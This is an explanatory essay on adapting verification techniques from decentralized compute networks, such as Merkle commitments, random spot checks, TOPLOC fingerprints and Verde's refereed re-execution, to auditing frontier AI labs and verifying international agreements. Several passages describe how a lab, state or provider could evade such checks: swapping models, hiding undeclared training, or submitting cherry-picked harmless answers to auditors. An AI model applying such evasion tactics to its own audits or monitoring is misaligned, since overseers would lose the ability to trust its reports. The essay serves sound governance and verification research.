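# Using Verification Methods from Decentralized Compute Networks to Audit and Govern Frontier AI

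## Anonymous providers, AI labs and states: who must prove what to whom

In a decentralized compute network, independent and often anonymous providers run artificial intelligence (AI) workloads on their own machines for pay. A provider may own one graphics card at home or a room full of specialized chips, and the buyer usually knows only its cryptographic key. The work is mainly training, which adjusts the numbers (the weights) that make up a model, and inference, which runs a finished model on a user's input. Since buyers cannot see the machines, the designers of these networks have had to build ways to check that a provider did the work it charges for.

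Governments and auditors now have a similar problem with the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI. A few companies, called labs here, develop these models in data centers closed to outsiders. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which each company would bring in an "independent external auditor" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have since agreed to hire those auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Researchers are also asking how rival states might check each other under a treaty.

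In all these settings, a prover must support a claim about its computation or model, and a verifier checks that claim. Decentralized compute networks have working tools for this, but whether an auditor or treaty inspector can use them depends a good deal on who the prover is.

### Three provers

| | Anonymous provider | Lab under audit | State under an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive to cheat | Lower costs on each job | Speed against competitors | Advantage over a rival that complies |
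| Resources | One graphics card or more | Thousands of chips, expert staff | The chips of all its companies, plus intelligence services |
| Secrets to protect | Few of its own | Weights, code, training and user data | The same, plus military and intelligence work |
| Control of the hardware | Full | Full, or shared with a cloud company | Full, including the site and the law that governs it |
| Worth of one successful violation | Less than the price of a job | Perhaps an early release of a risky model | Perhaps a strategic lead |
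| Replacement or expulsion | Easy, but the provider can return | Hard: few labs can do the same work | Hardly possible |

An anonymous provider's motive for cheating is money, and the sums are small. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes an open market for inference, where the typical cheat is a provider that passes off a smaller model as the one the buyer requested and keeps the difference in running costs. As long as honest work is profitable, the provider saves less by cheating on a job than the buyer pays for it. The provider also has little to hide, because it usually runs an openly published model that an auditor can run too. The buyer is the one with a confidentiality concern, because the provider can read the buyer's prompts.

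A lab's reasons to cheat would differ from an anonymous provider's. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that competition pushes even well-meaning developers to give less weight to national-security risks, and they cite press reports of labs that rushed releases or fell short of commitments to invest in safety. This shows the pressure a lab would be under when filling in records for an auditor, though none of it amounts to forging them. The amount a lab could gain by releasing a model months before a competitor also has no obvious limit.

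The lab also runs the machines. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a study of power meters as a monitoring tool, lists the workload, number formats, clock speeds and hardware idle states as things the prover still controls even when the verifier has a meter it trusts. The verifier sees the power draw and must infer the rest. A decentralized network that can't see inside a provider's machine can repeat the job on another one. To repeat a lab's work, an auditor would need the lab's weights and code, which the lab will not allow off its premises.

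The harshest assumptions appear in work on agreements between rival states. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a monitoring design, assumes that the prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies and has the most advanced cyberattack abilities in the world. It assumes the same of the verifier, which may want to use the inspections to steal weights, code and training data. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that under some agreements each state would have to demonstrate its own compliance while checking everyone else's. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may need to cover that work too. A state would then have to demonstrate compliance through openness that it believes would make it less secure.

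Replacement separates the cases most sharply, I would have thought, of all the rows in the table.

A buyer who catches a provider cheating can send the next job elsewhere. Nobody can do that with a lab whose model has few equals. The September accord carries no legal penalty, and Trump called it "morally binding". Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees and reciprocal non-compliance as measures against a state, all of which also harm the party that imposes them.

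### Why a provider can come back under a new name

Expulsion is a weak penalty in an open network too, because the network cannot keep the provider out. In Lin and Zhang's market, anyone can generate a new key, so a quarantined provider can rejoin under another identity at no cost.

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, which predates decentralized compute networks, examines a general form of the problem. Remote computers know each other only through messages, and one of them must tell whether two identities belong to different parties. Without a trusted authority to vouch for the identities, it can either test them itself or rely on other identities it has already accepted.

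A direct test gives each identity a task that uses up a machine's resources, such as a hard computational puzzle. But a party with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. And unless every identity takes the test at the same moment, one party can pass any number of times by reusing the same machine. Vouching also fails, because a large enough group of false identities can vouch for any number of others. Douceur concludes that large open systems cannot rule out such Sybil identities (many names, one party) unless a central authority certifies each identity.

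An anonymous provider can operate under several names, which undermines two defenses. When a network gives the same job to three providers and accepts the majority answer, all three may be the same party, and a provider banned for cheating may return under a new name. Lin and Zhang therefore reduce the benefit of taking a new name. The network locks a newcomer's earnings for a while as a deposit and checks new arrivals far more often than old ones. A provider handling 2,000 jobs a day would go through about 21 re-runs before its deposit reached full size.

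A lab or a state cannot shed its identity in this way. Company registers, courts and other governments can certify who it is, while an open network has no such authority. A data center with thousands of chips also does not vanish and reopen under another key, and a lab that an auditor catches this year will have the same staff and customers next year. An inspector has to worry that a single, well-known party owns or does more than it has declared, which is nearly the reverse of a Sybil attack.

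### Commitments, Merkle roots and spot checks

Networks commonly check an untrusted provider by making it commit to its records and then inspecting a few of them. To commit to a record, the provider publishes the record's hash, a short fingerprint that can be computed from data of any length. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, so a record that is changed later will no longer match. The hash does not reveal the record, though if the record is short enough to guess, the provider first mixes in a secret random number.

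Suppose a provider has run eight jobs. It hashes the record of each job, prompt and output together, to get eight fingerprints. It hashes these in pairs to get four, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the last two together to get a single fingerprint, the Merkle root, which it publishes. Once the root is published, the verifier picks a record at random, say number 5. The provider hands over record 5 and three fingerprints: the one for record 6, the one that covers records 7 and 8, and the one that covers records 1 to 4. The verifier uses these to recompute the path from record 5 to the root. If the result matches the published root, record 5 is the one the provider committed to. The method scales because even with a million records, the provider sends only about twenty fingerprints for each record checked.

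A match with the root shows only that the record is unchanged. To check that the record is true, the verifier needs another test, often re-execution, which means running the job again to see whether it gives the claimed output. The jobs to be audited must be chosen after the work is logged, because a provider that knew the choice in advance could do only those jobs honestly. Lin and Zhang choose them with a public random number that appears only after the logging deadline, so anyone can recompute the selection and the operator cannot secretly exempt a provider it favors.

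How much does such a spot check catch? Let *f* be the share of false records and *k* the number of random draws. Each draw misses the false records with probability 1 − *f*, so all *k* draws miss them with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

This assumes that the draws are independent, which is nearly true when the records far outnumber the draws, and that the test detects every false record drawn. If 1% of the records are false, 300 draws have about a 95% chance of catching at least one, and that chance is about the same for ten million records as for ten thousand. Fewer draws are needed when a larger share of the records is false. *Probabilistic Verification*, by the compute network TIG, gives the example of a batch in which half the results are fake, where three samples expose the fraud 87.5% of the time.

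If one record in a million is false, the same 300 draws have about a 0.03% chance of including a false one. In a set of one million records, a verifier would have to open 950,000 to have a 95% chance of finding the single false one.

*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, examines both large and small losses in files stored on untrusted servers. If a server has damaged 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks, checking 460 random blocks reveals the damage with a probability above 99%. The paper finds spot checks unsatisfactory when only one block is damaged. It links the size of the loss to the server's motive. A server that discards data to sell the same space twice has to discard a lot before it makes any money, while a server that wants to protect its reputation may be hiding a very small loss. For small losses, the paper proposes storing the file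 with enough redundancy that its owner can repair them.

A provider in an open network is like the server that cheats for money. One false answer earns it a fraction of a small payment, so it has to cheat often to profit, and re-running randomly drawn jobs is a good way to catch frequent cheating. The network can make cheating lose money on average without catching every false answer by requiring a stake, a deposit that the provider forfeits if caught. In Lin and Zhang's example, where a week of unpaid earnings serves as the deposit, about 0.32 re-runs per provider per day are enough, whether the provider handles 200 jobs a day or 20,000. At 20,000 jobs a day, almost any single false answer would go undetected, and the buyer would lose the price of one job.

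An auditor can rely on the same arithmetic when only large violations matter. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to computing that uses thousands of high-end chips over several months, and they warn that methods based on random sampling may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise. If a forbidden training run accounts for 1% of a data center's records, and the lab has disguised those records as something else, testing 300 randomly drawn records with a reliable method will probably find it. But if the harm lies in a few conversations in which a model helped somebody build a weapon, the auditor is looking for one record in a million, and redundancy cannot undo the harm. Sampling also cannot select a record that the prover never included under the Merkle root, however many draws the auditor makes.

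### The covert adversary

The formula gives a probability of detection, but how high that probability must be depends on what the prover would lose if caught. Cryptographers have traditionally considered two kinds of adversary, a semi-honest one that follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, and a malicious one that may do anything. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, adds an intermediate kind, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat only if it expects to escape detection. The model was meant for business, politics and diplomacy, where honesty cannot be assumed but companies and institutions cannot risk the embarrassment of exposure.

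Their definition quantifies this with a deterrence factor ε, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. A protocol has an ε-deterrent if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε. The guarantee covers only the runs in which an adversary cheats, because no protocol could expose an adversary in half of all runs if it cheated in only one out of 100. Their basic protocol achieves ε = 1/2, and more work raises this to 9/10. A cheat that goes undetected still succeeds completely, so the protection comes from the fear of detection.

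Several designs for frontier verification now start from this model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) uses it for agreements between rival nations, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* explains its appeal. An openly hostile attacker can try again after every failure, but a covert one loses as soon as a single attempt is detected. The verifier can therefore combine several imperfect checks until the chance of detection, multiplied by the attacker's loss from being detected, exceeds the expected gain from cheating.

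The covert adversary model fits some of the three provers better than others. An anonymous provider that can create new identities for free has no reputation to lose, so without a stake it barely fits the model. A lab or a state has a reputation, and contracts or alliances that depend on it, which already deter cheating to some extent. But it could also gain much more by cheating. A state that expected a lasting military advantage from one secret project might accept a risk of exposure that would ruin any provider's business.

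The working draft also describes an attribution problem. A fingerprint mismatch may result from fraud, a fault in the checking software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If a prover can plausibly blame a malfunction, the risk of detection deters it less. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will not last long. Networks can tolerate some false alarms. Lin and Zhang calculate that, with a test that catches 90% of the cheating it examines, a false-alarm rate of up to 0.9% is workable if honest providers accept losing 1% of their income. At that rate, an honest lab checked 300 times would have about a 93% chance of being falsely accused at least once. A test accurate enough for a market in cheap inference could therefore undermine a treaty, unless the parties had agreed beforehand on how to investigate alarms.

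### Four tasks, and two kinds of claim

So far the prover's records have been the whole subject. A verifier of frontier AI usually wants to know more than whether they are accurate. Baker and colleagues begin from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors ask whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete, and they divide the work into four tasks:

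- **1.A:** The prover really did the computing that it declared, and has described it accurately.
- **1.B:** The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
- **2.A:** The known data centers did no large-scale work besides what the prover declared.
- **2.B:** The prover has no hidden data centers, nor scattered collections of chips that add up to one.

If all four hold, the prover cannot commit a large-scale violation except through small violations that add up across tasks. If one fails, the others are much less useful, because a prover that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught.

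A method that works well for one task may not help with another. Re-execution addresses task 1.A but does not detect undeclared work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* looks for undeclared work, which is task 2.A, but assumes that the declared work ran and leaves proving that to other methods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic in and out of a data center to address both tasks, but does not cover hidden sites.

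Public discussion of AI audits most easily blurs the line between 1.A and 1.B. An execution claim (1.A) is a claim that a given program ran on given inputs and gave given outputs. A property claim (1.B) is a claim about what a model is like or will do, such as that it is safe to deploy. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the verification of computing workloads and the verification of model properties as separate open problems. Suppose a lab reports that its model scored low on a test of dangerous abilities. Re-execution could settle the execution claim that this model took this test and produced these answers. If the test were a poor one, however, no number of repetitions would establish the property claim that the model lacks those abilities. Even an excellent test is of little use if the lab ran it on a different model from the one it sells,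 so 1.B has to build on 1.A.

A buyer in a compute network can ignore most of this. The buyer chooses the model, supplies the input and pays for the output, so it is up to the buyer to judge whether the model is good or safe. The output does not depend on what else the provider's machine did or how many other machines the provider owns. Baker and colleagues likewise conclude that a regulation that only requires a company to run the model it claims to run, and not a cheaper one, needs only task 1.A. The main exception is privacy. A provider can do a job correctly and still keep a copy of the prompt to sell, and re-execution will not reveal this. Lin and Zhang do not try to detect such copying, and send outside providers only jobs whose buyers have agreed to let strangers read them.

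## INTELLECT-2: spot checks on anonymous workers in a training run

In April 2025 Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and publishes the models it trains, started training a model with 32 billion parameters, or weights. Strangers did most of the computing. In its launch post, *INTELLECT-2*, the company invited anyone to join, and a machine with four consumer graphics cards was enough.

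Prime Intellect could use anonymous workers because it trained the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts mathematics and coding problems, a program grades each attempt as right or wrong, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts requires only inference, which many machines can do without communicating with each other. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that the workers' inference took about four and a half times as much computation as the training on Prime Intellect's own cluster. If workers had submitted fake answers, the model would have learned from them.

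### One batch, from seed to verdict

Each step of the run needed 4,096 answers, 16 to each of 256 problems. A worker first queries a server to find which step still needs answers. It then downloads the current weights, about 62 gigabytes, and compares their hash with the one the training machines publish, because answers from a corrupted copy could get an honest worker expelled.

The worker does not choose its problems. It calculates a seed, a number that fixes an otherwise random selection:

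seed = worker's address × step number + number of submissions already made in that step

A worker with the address 7,001 (real addresses are far longer) that has already submitted twice in step 12 would get the seed 84,014. The validator repeats the calculation and checks that the answers belong to the problems this seed selects. Without the rule, a worker could pick easy problems or reuse ones it had already solved. A worker also can't get a new set within the same step by discarding a hard one, because the count goes up only when it submits.

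While the model generates its answers, the worker uses a method called TOPLOC to make a commitment to the model's internal state every 32 tokens (words or parts of words). The main processor makes the commitments while the graphics card keeps generating, so the worker's throughput falls by only about 1%. The worker then uploads the file, and an entry on a shared ledger alerts the validators.

The validators, which Prime Intellect trusted, recomputed a random subset of the submitted data and usually finished within a minute. The trainer used the files they accepted. If they rejected a file, the network slashed the stake of the worker that submitted it and evicted that worker from the pool. In the experiment with shorter answers, enough verified data for a training step was ready about 22 minutes after the new weights went out. The trainer took about as long to process a step, so the checks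 did not delay the run.

### How TOPLOC recognizes a model

Before a model picks its next token, it has turned the text so far into a list of several thousand numbers, called the final hidden state. A different model, or the same model with a different prompt, produces different numbers. Even two machines running the same model on the same text rarely get exactly the same list, because graphics cards round their results and may add numbers in a different order. An ordinary hash of the list would therefore be useless as a check, since a difference in the last digit changes the hash completely.

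Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, designed a fingerprint that tolerates rounding errors. They found that these errors mostly affect small values in the model's hidden states, while the largest values come out nearly the same on every machine. A worker therefore records only the 128 largest values for every 32 tokens. To avoid storing their positions separately, it computes a polynomial that passes through all 128 (position, value) points. The resulting commitment takes 258 bytes, with two bytes for each of the polynomial's 128 coefficients and two for encoding information. The full hidden states would take about 262,000 bytes, even for a small model. For a 10,000-token answer, the longest target length in the run, the commitments total about 80 kilobytes.

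The validator feeds the prompt and the worker's answer into its own copy of the model, finds its own 128 largest values, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. It accepts the answer if the two sets of numbers are close enough.

Checking an answer is much faster than generating it. A worker has to finish each token before it can start the next, and its chip spends most of that time moving data in and out of memory. The validator already has the whole text and can process every token in a single pass. Ong and colleagues, citing other researchers, say this makes checking up to 100 times faster. Prime Intellect later measured a smaller gain on a run that produced four million answers, where a check typically cost 25 times less than redoing the inference (*SYNTHETIC-2 Release*, 2025).

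Ong and colleagues tested detection with four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters and 2,000 prompts, generating 2,048 tokens for each prompt. The validator accepted every answer when it used the same model as the worker and rejected every answer when it used a different one. It also detected every hidden instruction added to the prompts, such as one to advertise a vitamin supplement, and every answer computed with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. In a separate test with 400 prompts, the validator accepted every honest answer, even when it and the worker ran on different graphics cards.

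Those perfect scores came from fairly easy tests. Ong and colleagues chose the acceptance thresholds after studying the errors in the same experiments. They also used separate models as substitutes, whereas a lab that wanted to deceive an auditor would more likely swap in a slightly retrained version of the declared model. The tests also don't establish whether the method reliably detects two common ways to save money. The margin between 16-bit and 8-bit numbers was so small that the method may be reliable only if both machines have the same configuration, and the researchers did not test whether it detects compression of the model's working memory.

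### Early stops and borrowed text

A worker can pass the TOPLOC check and still cheat, because the commitments show that the right model processed the text but not that the model generated it.

The simplest way for a worker to save work is to stop early. An answer must therefore either reach the maximum length or finish with an end-of-text token to which the model gave a probability above 0.1. If a worker cuts an answer off halfway and adds the end token, the model will normally give that token a much lower probability.

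A worker can save more computation by having a small model write the answer and then running the large model over the finished text once, which produces valid commitments. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this. The INTELLECT-2 validators therefore also checked the probability the large model assigned to each token. When a model generates its own text, most of these probabilities are close to 1. Text from a smaller model produces a second cluster near 0, from tokens the large model would rarely have generated.

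This screen is statistical, so a small model that closely imitates the large one would presumably be harder to detect. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (June 2025) acknowledges that the original TOPLOC could not detect changes in how a worker picks its tokens. TOPLOC's second version takes the random numbers used in each pick from a reproducible source, so a validator can estimate which token the worker should have picked, with a known margin of error.

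Workers also graded their own answers. The validators checked that the grades and other reported figures were within fixed bounds and that the trainer could read the file, but a worker that marked a wrong answer as right would have passed both checks. Jaghouar and colleagues do not list re-grading among the checks, although it would have taken very little computation for mathematics problems.

### Stakes without money

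Slashing normally works because a provider loses something it values. Prime Intellect's *Deploy Worker on Your Own GPUs*, the set-up guide for this network, has a new worker stake 200 tokens (the network's own currency) that the company has just sent it. The company also didn't promise any pay. Its *Contribution Guidelines* call contributed computing power "purely a donation and for testing purposes only", and its *Grouping for Smaller GPUs in SYNTHETIC-2* gives the same answer to contributors who ask about future rewards. The stakes therefore had no real value, except to a contributor betting that the company would one day honor them. A worker that cheated still risked losing its place in the pool and its recorded contributions.

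The workers were not complete strangers. A sample log in the set-up guide shows a worker waiting for the network to whitelist it before it can join. Prime Intellect's *Rent & Contribute Compute* describes another option, in which people could contribute machines that the company managed.

The run showed that the checks are fast and work on mixed hardware. It showed very little about deterrence, because workers could neither earn nor lose money by cheating. Jaghouar and colleagues don't say how many cheats the validators caught. For the later run, which drew 1,253 graphics cards, Prime Intellect reports 37 slashes in four million answers and counts them as false positives, a rate of 0.000925%. At that rate, an honest lab checked 300 times would have about a 0.3% chance of a false accusation, which even a treaty might tolerate. The rate per check would be higher if the validators checked only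 some of the answers. Because the count includes no confirmed cheats, it can't be used to estimate what share of cheating the validators would have detected.

In the later run, SYNTHETIC-2, groups of machines split a large model between them, and when a result failed, the validators replayed it stage by stage to find the first faulty machine. Prime Intellect has since moved its main training runs away from volunteers. Its next model didn't need these checks; Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* describes two months of training on one cluster of 512 high-end chips. The company's current product page, *Own Your Intelligence*, offers customers dedicated clusters that its team operates. According to Sacra, an investment-research site, customers had run more than 10,000 training jobs on the company's Lab platform by the time it launched.

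### Would the checks work on a closed lab?

The INTELLECT-2 checks relied on five conditions:

1. The validator had the same weights as the workers.
2. The party that needed the result trusted the validator.
3. The training itself took place on trusted machines.
4. The buyer set the problems.
5. Nobody needed to know what else the workers' chips were doing.

A closed lab's weights stay on its premises, so an auditor would have to redo the computation there, on a machine that both sides accept. If the lab supplies both the answers and the weights, a match shows only that those weights produce those answers, and the lab may be using another model elsewhere. The lab could commit to its weights by publishing the hash of each version in advance, but someone would still have to establish that those are the weights in use.

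Reinforcement learning also produces many versions of the model. In the INTELLECT-3 run, the chips receive new weights while they are still generating, so one answer may come from several versions (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, *INTELLECT-3*, 2025). The validator would need every version involved and a record of where in the answer each one started.

The commitments could leak information, because anyone who knows the right positions can read the 128 values out of the polynomial. This hardly matters when the weights are public, but a lab with private weights would probably want to keep the commitments on its own premises and publish only a Merkle root that covers them.

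Trust was easy to arrange in INTELLECT-2 because Prime Intellect was checking work for its own use. In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) object that TOPLOC's trusted validator brings back the central authority that a decentralized network is meant to avoid. They propose drawing verifiers at random from the network's own machines, assuming most are honest, and estimate that a check takes about 1% of the computation of the original inference. This may suit an open network, but it would be worse for a lab, because every additional verifier needs access to the weights. Between rival states, the verifier may also be hostile. Ong and colleagues warn that a customer could search for unusual prompts on which honest computations fail the check. A state might use such prompts to make a false accusation.

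The third condition limits the method most. TOPLOC takes little chip time because a model reads text much faster than it generates it. In training, the chips already process whole texts at once, so a verifier that repeats a training step needs roughly as much chip time as the lab used. This didn't matter for INTELLECT-2, because Prime Intellect did the training itself, but an auditor of a lab would want to check the training steps.

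Still, inference accounted for about four-fifths of the computation in INTELLECT-2, and Jaghouar and colleagues expect its share to grow as models train on harder problems. If frontier labs train in a similar way, an auditor with access to the weights could check much of a reinforcement-learning run with little computation. The auditor would need another method to check the earlier training on ordinary text.

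In normal operation, a lab or its customers choose the inputs, and recomputation can't show whether the lab was allowed to train on them. In a safety test, the auditor can choose the questions, but the seed rule would have to change. An INTELLECT-2 worker could find out which problems it would get later, but this gained it little because it had to answer them with weights that did not exist yet. A lab that knew the test questions in advance could prepare its model for them. The seed should therefore include a public random number that appears only after the lab has committed to its weights.

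Labs, unlike the workers, also have a motive to make their models look harmless. A lab could run the model several times on each question and submit the most harmless answer, which would pass the original TOPLOC checks because the declared model did generate it. If the auditor supplied the random numbers used to pick tokens, as the second version of TOPLOC makes possible, the lab would have much less freedom to choose among answers.

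No such adjustment meets the fifth condition, because recomputation does not detect undeclared work. A lab could pass every check while training another model in the next data hall.

An audit could still keep the same order of steps. The lab first commits to its weights and to the records of its practice answers. A random number that neither side controls then selects some of those records, along with new questions for the model, and a validator inside the lab recomputes the answers. The spot-check formula gives the number of records needed. The audit would have to drop the outside copy of the weights, the validator that one party runs for itself, and eviction as a penalty.

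## Verde: settling disputes by re-running one step

INTELLECT-2 kept the training itself on Prime Intellect's own machines. Gensyn, a company building another decentralized compute network, wanted strangers to do that part as well. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes its method. The buyer gives the same job to two or more providers and compares their results. If the results match, the buyer accepts them. If not, a referee finds the first operation where the two computations differ and re-runs only that operation. This takes so little computing power that the buyer can act as referee.

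The approach, called refereed delegation, comes from work by the cryptographers Canetti, Riva and Rothblum on ordinary computer programs. If two parties run the same program from the same state and end in different states, there must be a first step where their results differ. At least one of them got that step wrong, and a referee can find out which by re-running that step.

### Twenty rounds for a million steps

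Suppose two providers each train a model for a million steps, from the same starting weights and the same data, and finish with different weights. To find the step where they first diverged, the referee asks both for the hash of their weights at step 500,000. If the hashes differ, the providers diverged in the first half. If the hashes match, they diverged in the second half, and the referee next asks about step 750,000. Each round halves the range, so 20 rounds are enough to get from a million steps down to one (2^20 is 1,048,576).

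Arun and colleagues dropped pure halving because computing hashes takes much longer than sending them. Hashing an 8-billion-parameter model, together with the running averages used in training, took them about 15 seconds on a desktop chip. At that speed, a million hashes would take 174 days. Their providers therefore save the model at only *N* points during the run and send all *N* hashes at once. Once the referee finds the disputed stretch, the providers re-run it and save the model at another *N* points within it. With *N* = 100, three rounds cover a million steps.

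The re-running adds up to this share of the original job:

1/*N* + 1/*N*² + 1/*N*³ + … = 1/(*N* − 1)

That share is about 5% for *N* = 20 and 1% for *N* = 100. With pure halving, *N* is 2 and the share is 100%, so the providers would have to redo the whole job. A larger *N* requires more storage. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 20 saved copies of the weights take a few hundred gigabytes and 100 copies take a few terabytes.

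One training step of a large model is still too much for a small referee. But a step consists of a fixed sequence of operations, mostly matrix multiplications, and each provider makes a record of every operation in the disputed step. The record names the operation and the source of its inputs, and includes hashes of the inputs and outputs. The Merkle root of these records is also the hash that the provider gave for that step in the earlier rounds, so it cannot now change its account. The referee compares the two lists and goes to the first record that differs:

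- If the providers applied different operations, the referee looks up which one the buyer's model calls for.
- If they used different inputs, the referee traces the input to an earlier record on which both agree, or to the saved model at the start of the step.
- If they used the same inputs and got different outputs, the referee runs the operation.

Only the last case requires the referee to do much computation. Even the largest operation in a typical language model can be split into pieces that need a few dozen megabytes of memory. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the resources required to run the model.

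### One honest provider is enough

If at least one provider is honest, the referee will accept its result, even if all the others cheat. A majority vote would need most of them to be honest. If all the providers cheat in different ways, the referee exposes all but one and accepts that provider's wrong result. If they all return the same wrong result, there is no dispute, so the referee doesn't check it.

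In an open network this brings back the Sybil problem, since one owner can register under two names and supply both results. Arun and colleagues add that providers who rent machines in the same data center may suffer the same fault. The guarantee therefore depends on which providers get the job, and the dispute procedure cannot correct a poor choice.

It is also a guarantee about execution only. According to Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production*, the company uses Verde in a prediction market called Judge, so that others can check that the verdicts there really came from the declared AI model, though not that they are right. (A related line of research, *Refereed Learning* (2025), applies the idea of competing provers to claims about models themselves.)

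### Why honest machines disagree

Verde requires an exact match, so it cannot ignore the rounding differences between chips that TOPLOC tolerates. These differences arise because AI models use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of digits. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

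A graphics chip divides a sum of thousands of terms among many small processors. Different chips divide it differently, so their results can differ slightly. These differences grow during training because each step starts from the weights the last one produced. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same models on three types of Nvidia chip. They used the same software and random seed and switched on the software's determinism settings, but the weights still diverged. Ortega, Decker and Boneville, writing for Gensyn, also observe that such settings make results repeatable on one kind of hardware but not across several.

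Under Verde, two honest providers with different chips would dispute each other's results, and the referee would rule against whichever provider added numbers in a different order than the referee's machine. Researchers have found three ways to avoid this problem.

### Fixing the order of addition

Gensyn's solution is a library called RepOps, which makes every chip add in the same order. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a separate sum. RepOps lets a chip compute the entries in any order and at the same time, but the terms within each entry have to go in sequence. This leaves some of the chip's processors idle, so the work takes longer. Arun and colleagues measured the extra time against standard software:

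| Model | Chip | Extra time, inference | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% |
| Llama (1 billion) | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama (1 billion) | A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama (8 billion) | A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The buyer also pays for at least two runs. Training the 1-billion-parameter model twice on A100 chips with RepOps would therefore cost about 3.3 times as much as training it once normally. By comparison, a cryptographic proof of the same work would cost at least 10,000 times as much as the work itself.

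These tests used 32-bit numbers and a single graphics chip per provider, while a frontier lab spreads each training step over thousands of chips and mostly uses shorter number formats. In its current documentation, Gensyn also promises identical inference results across different parallel layouts, which would remove the single-chip limit for finished models.

### Logging the rounding

Srivastava and colleagues had earlier let each chip add in its own order and dealt with the resulting rounding differences afterwards. The trainer computes in 64-bit numbers and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits. Differences between chips mostly affect the last digits of the 64-bit number, so the rounding removes them unless a value falls almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, in which case one chip may round up and another down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in these close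 cases, and an auditor with a different chip copies the logged choice.

This method gave exactly the same weights on all three chip types, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The logs are a larger problem, because they took up at least 18 megabytes per step for the small language model, or 18 terabytes for a million steps. The auditor needed only about 20 of the roughly 92 million entries in each step, but nobody knew in advance which ones.

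A trainer could also choose its rounding directions to steer the result slightly. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a minor risk because the trainer would still have to use the agreed data and settings. Arun and colleagues object that the errors may not always stay within the extra digits. They also point out that the method needs a longer number format than the model uses, and claim that RepOps would work with shorter formats. Their tests did not go below 32 bits, so they had not yet shown this advantage.

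### Recording the conditions

Both methods slow down the prover. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, published in June 2026, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that ordinary inference needs neither of them. Cankaya ran models from five developers on unmodified software, with no determinism settings, and compared repeated runs. The outputs were identical in every bit as long as five conditions stayed the same:

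1. the type of chip
2. the software versions, including any custom code
3. the weights, in the number format in use
4. the parallel layout, meaning how the chips divide up the model
5. the batch size, meaning how many requests the chips process together

The first four rarely change while a model is in service. The batch size changes constantly with the number of users waiting, but a lab can record it as one whole number each time the model runs. The other users' inputs in the batch made no difference. A lab could therefore keep a short log without changing its inference software.

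The exception is instructions called atomic additions, which let many processors add to the same running total as soon as each is ready. The order then depends on chance events such as a memory delay, and a log of the five conditions is not enough to reproduce it. In the tests, this affected only some models compressed to whole-number formats. One of them gave identical results again when Cankaya switched to a different routine for the same calculation. Some training software also uses atomic additions. Cankaya did not test training, but deterministic replacements exist for it, and some frontier developers already prefer them.

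An auditor does not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chip types on an ordinary processor (CPU), and tested it on a model with 4 billion parameters. The program matched all 71 million intermediate numbers in one block of the model, run on a 4,000-token text. It failed for the H100 chip on very short texts, where Nvidia's software sometimes uses a proprietary routine that the program does not model. It also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most frontier models.

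This matters most between rival states. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, also by Cankaya, assumes that neither side will trust a processor it did not make. A state that cannot make competitive AI chips may still be able to make a CPU.

The CPU would be slow, but the auditor can check a sample. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya's figures imply that about 30 server CPUs could re-run 3,200 requests of typical length in a day. If 0.1% of a lab's records were false and each request were drawn independently, that sample would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. However, the sample consists of 50 batches of 64 requests. If the lab falsified whole batches, the auditor would have only 50 independent draws, and the chance would fall to about 5%. The auditor should therefore draw single requests from many batches,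 which is possible because the contents of the other requests do not affect the result.

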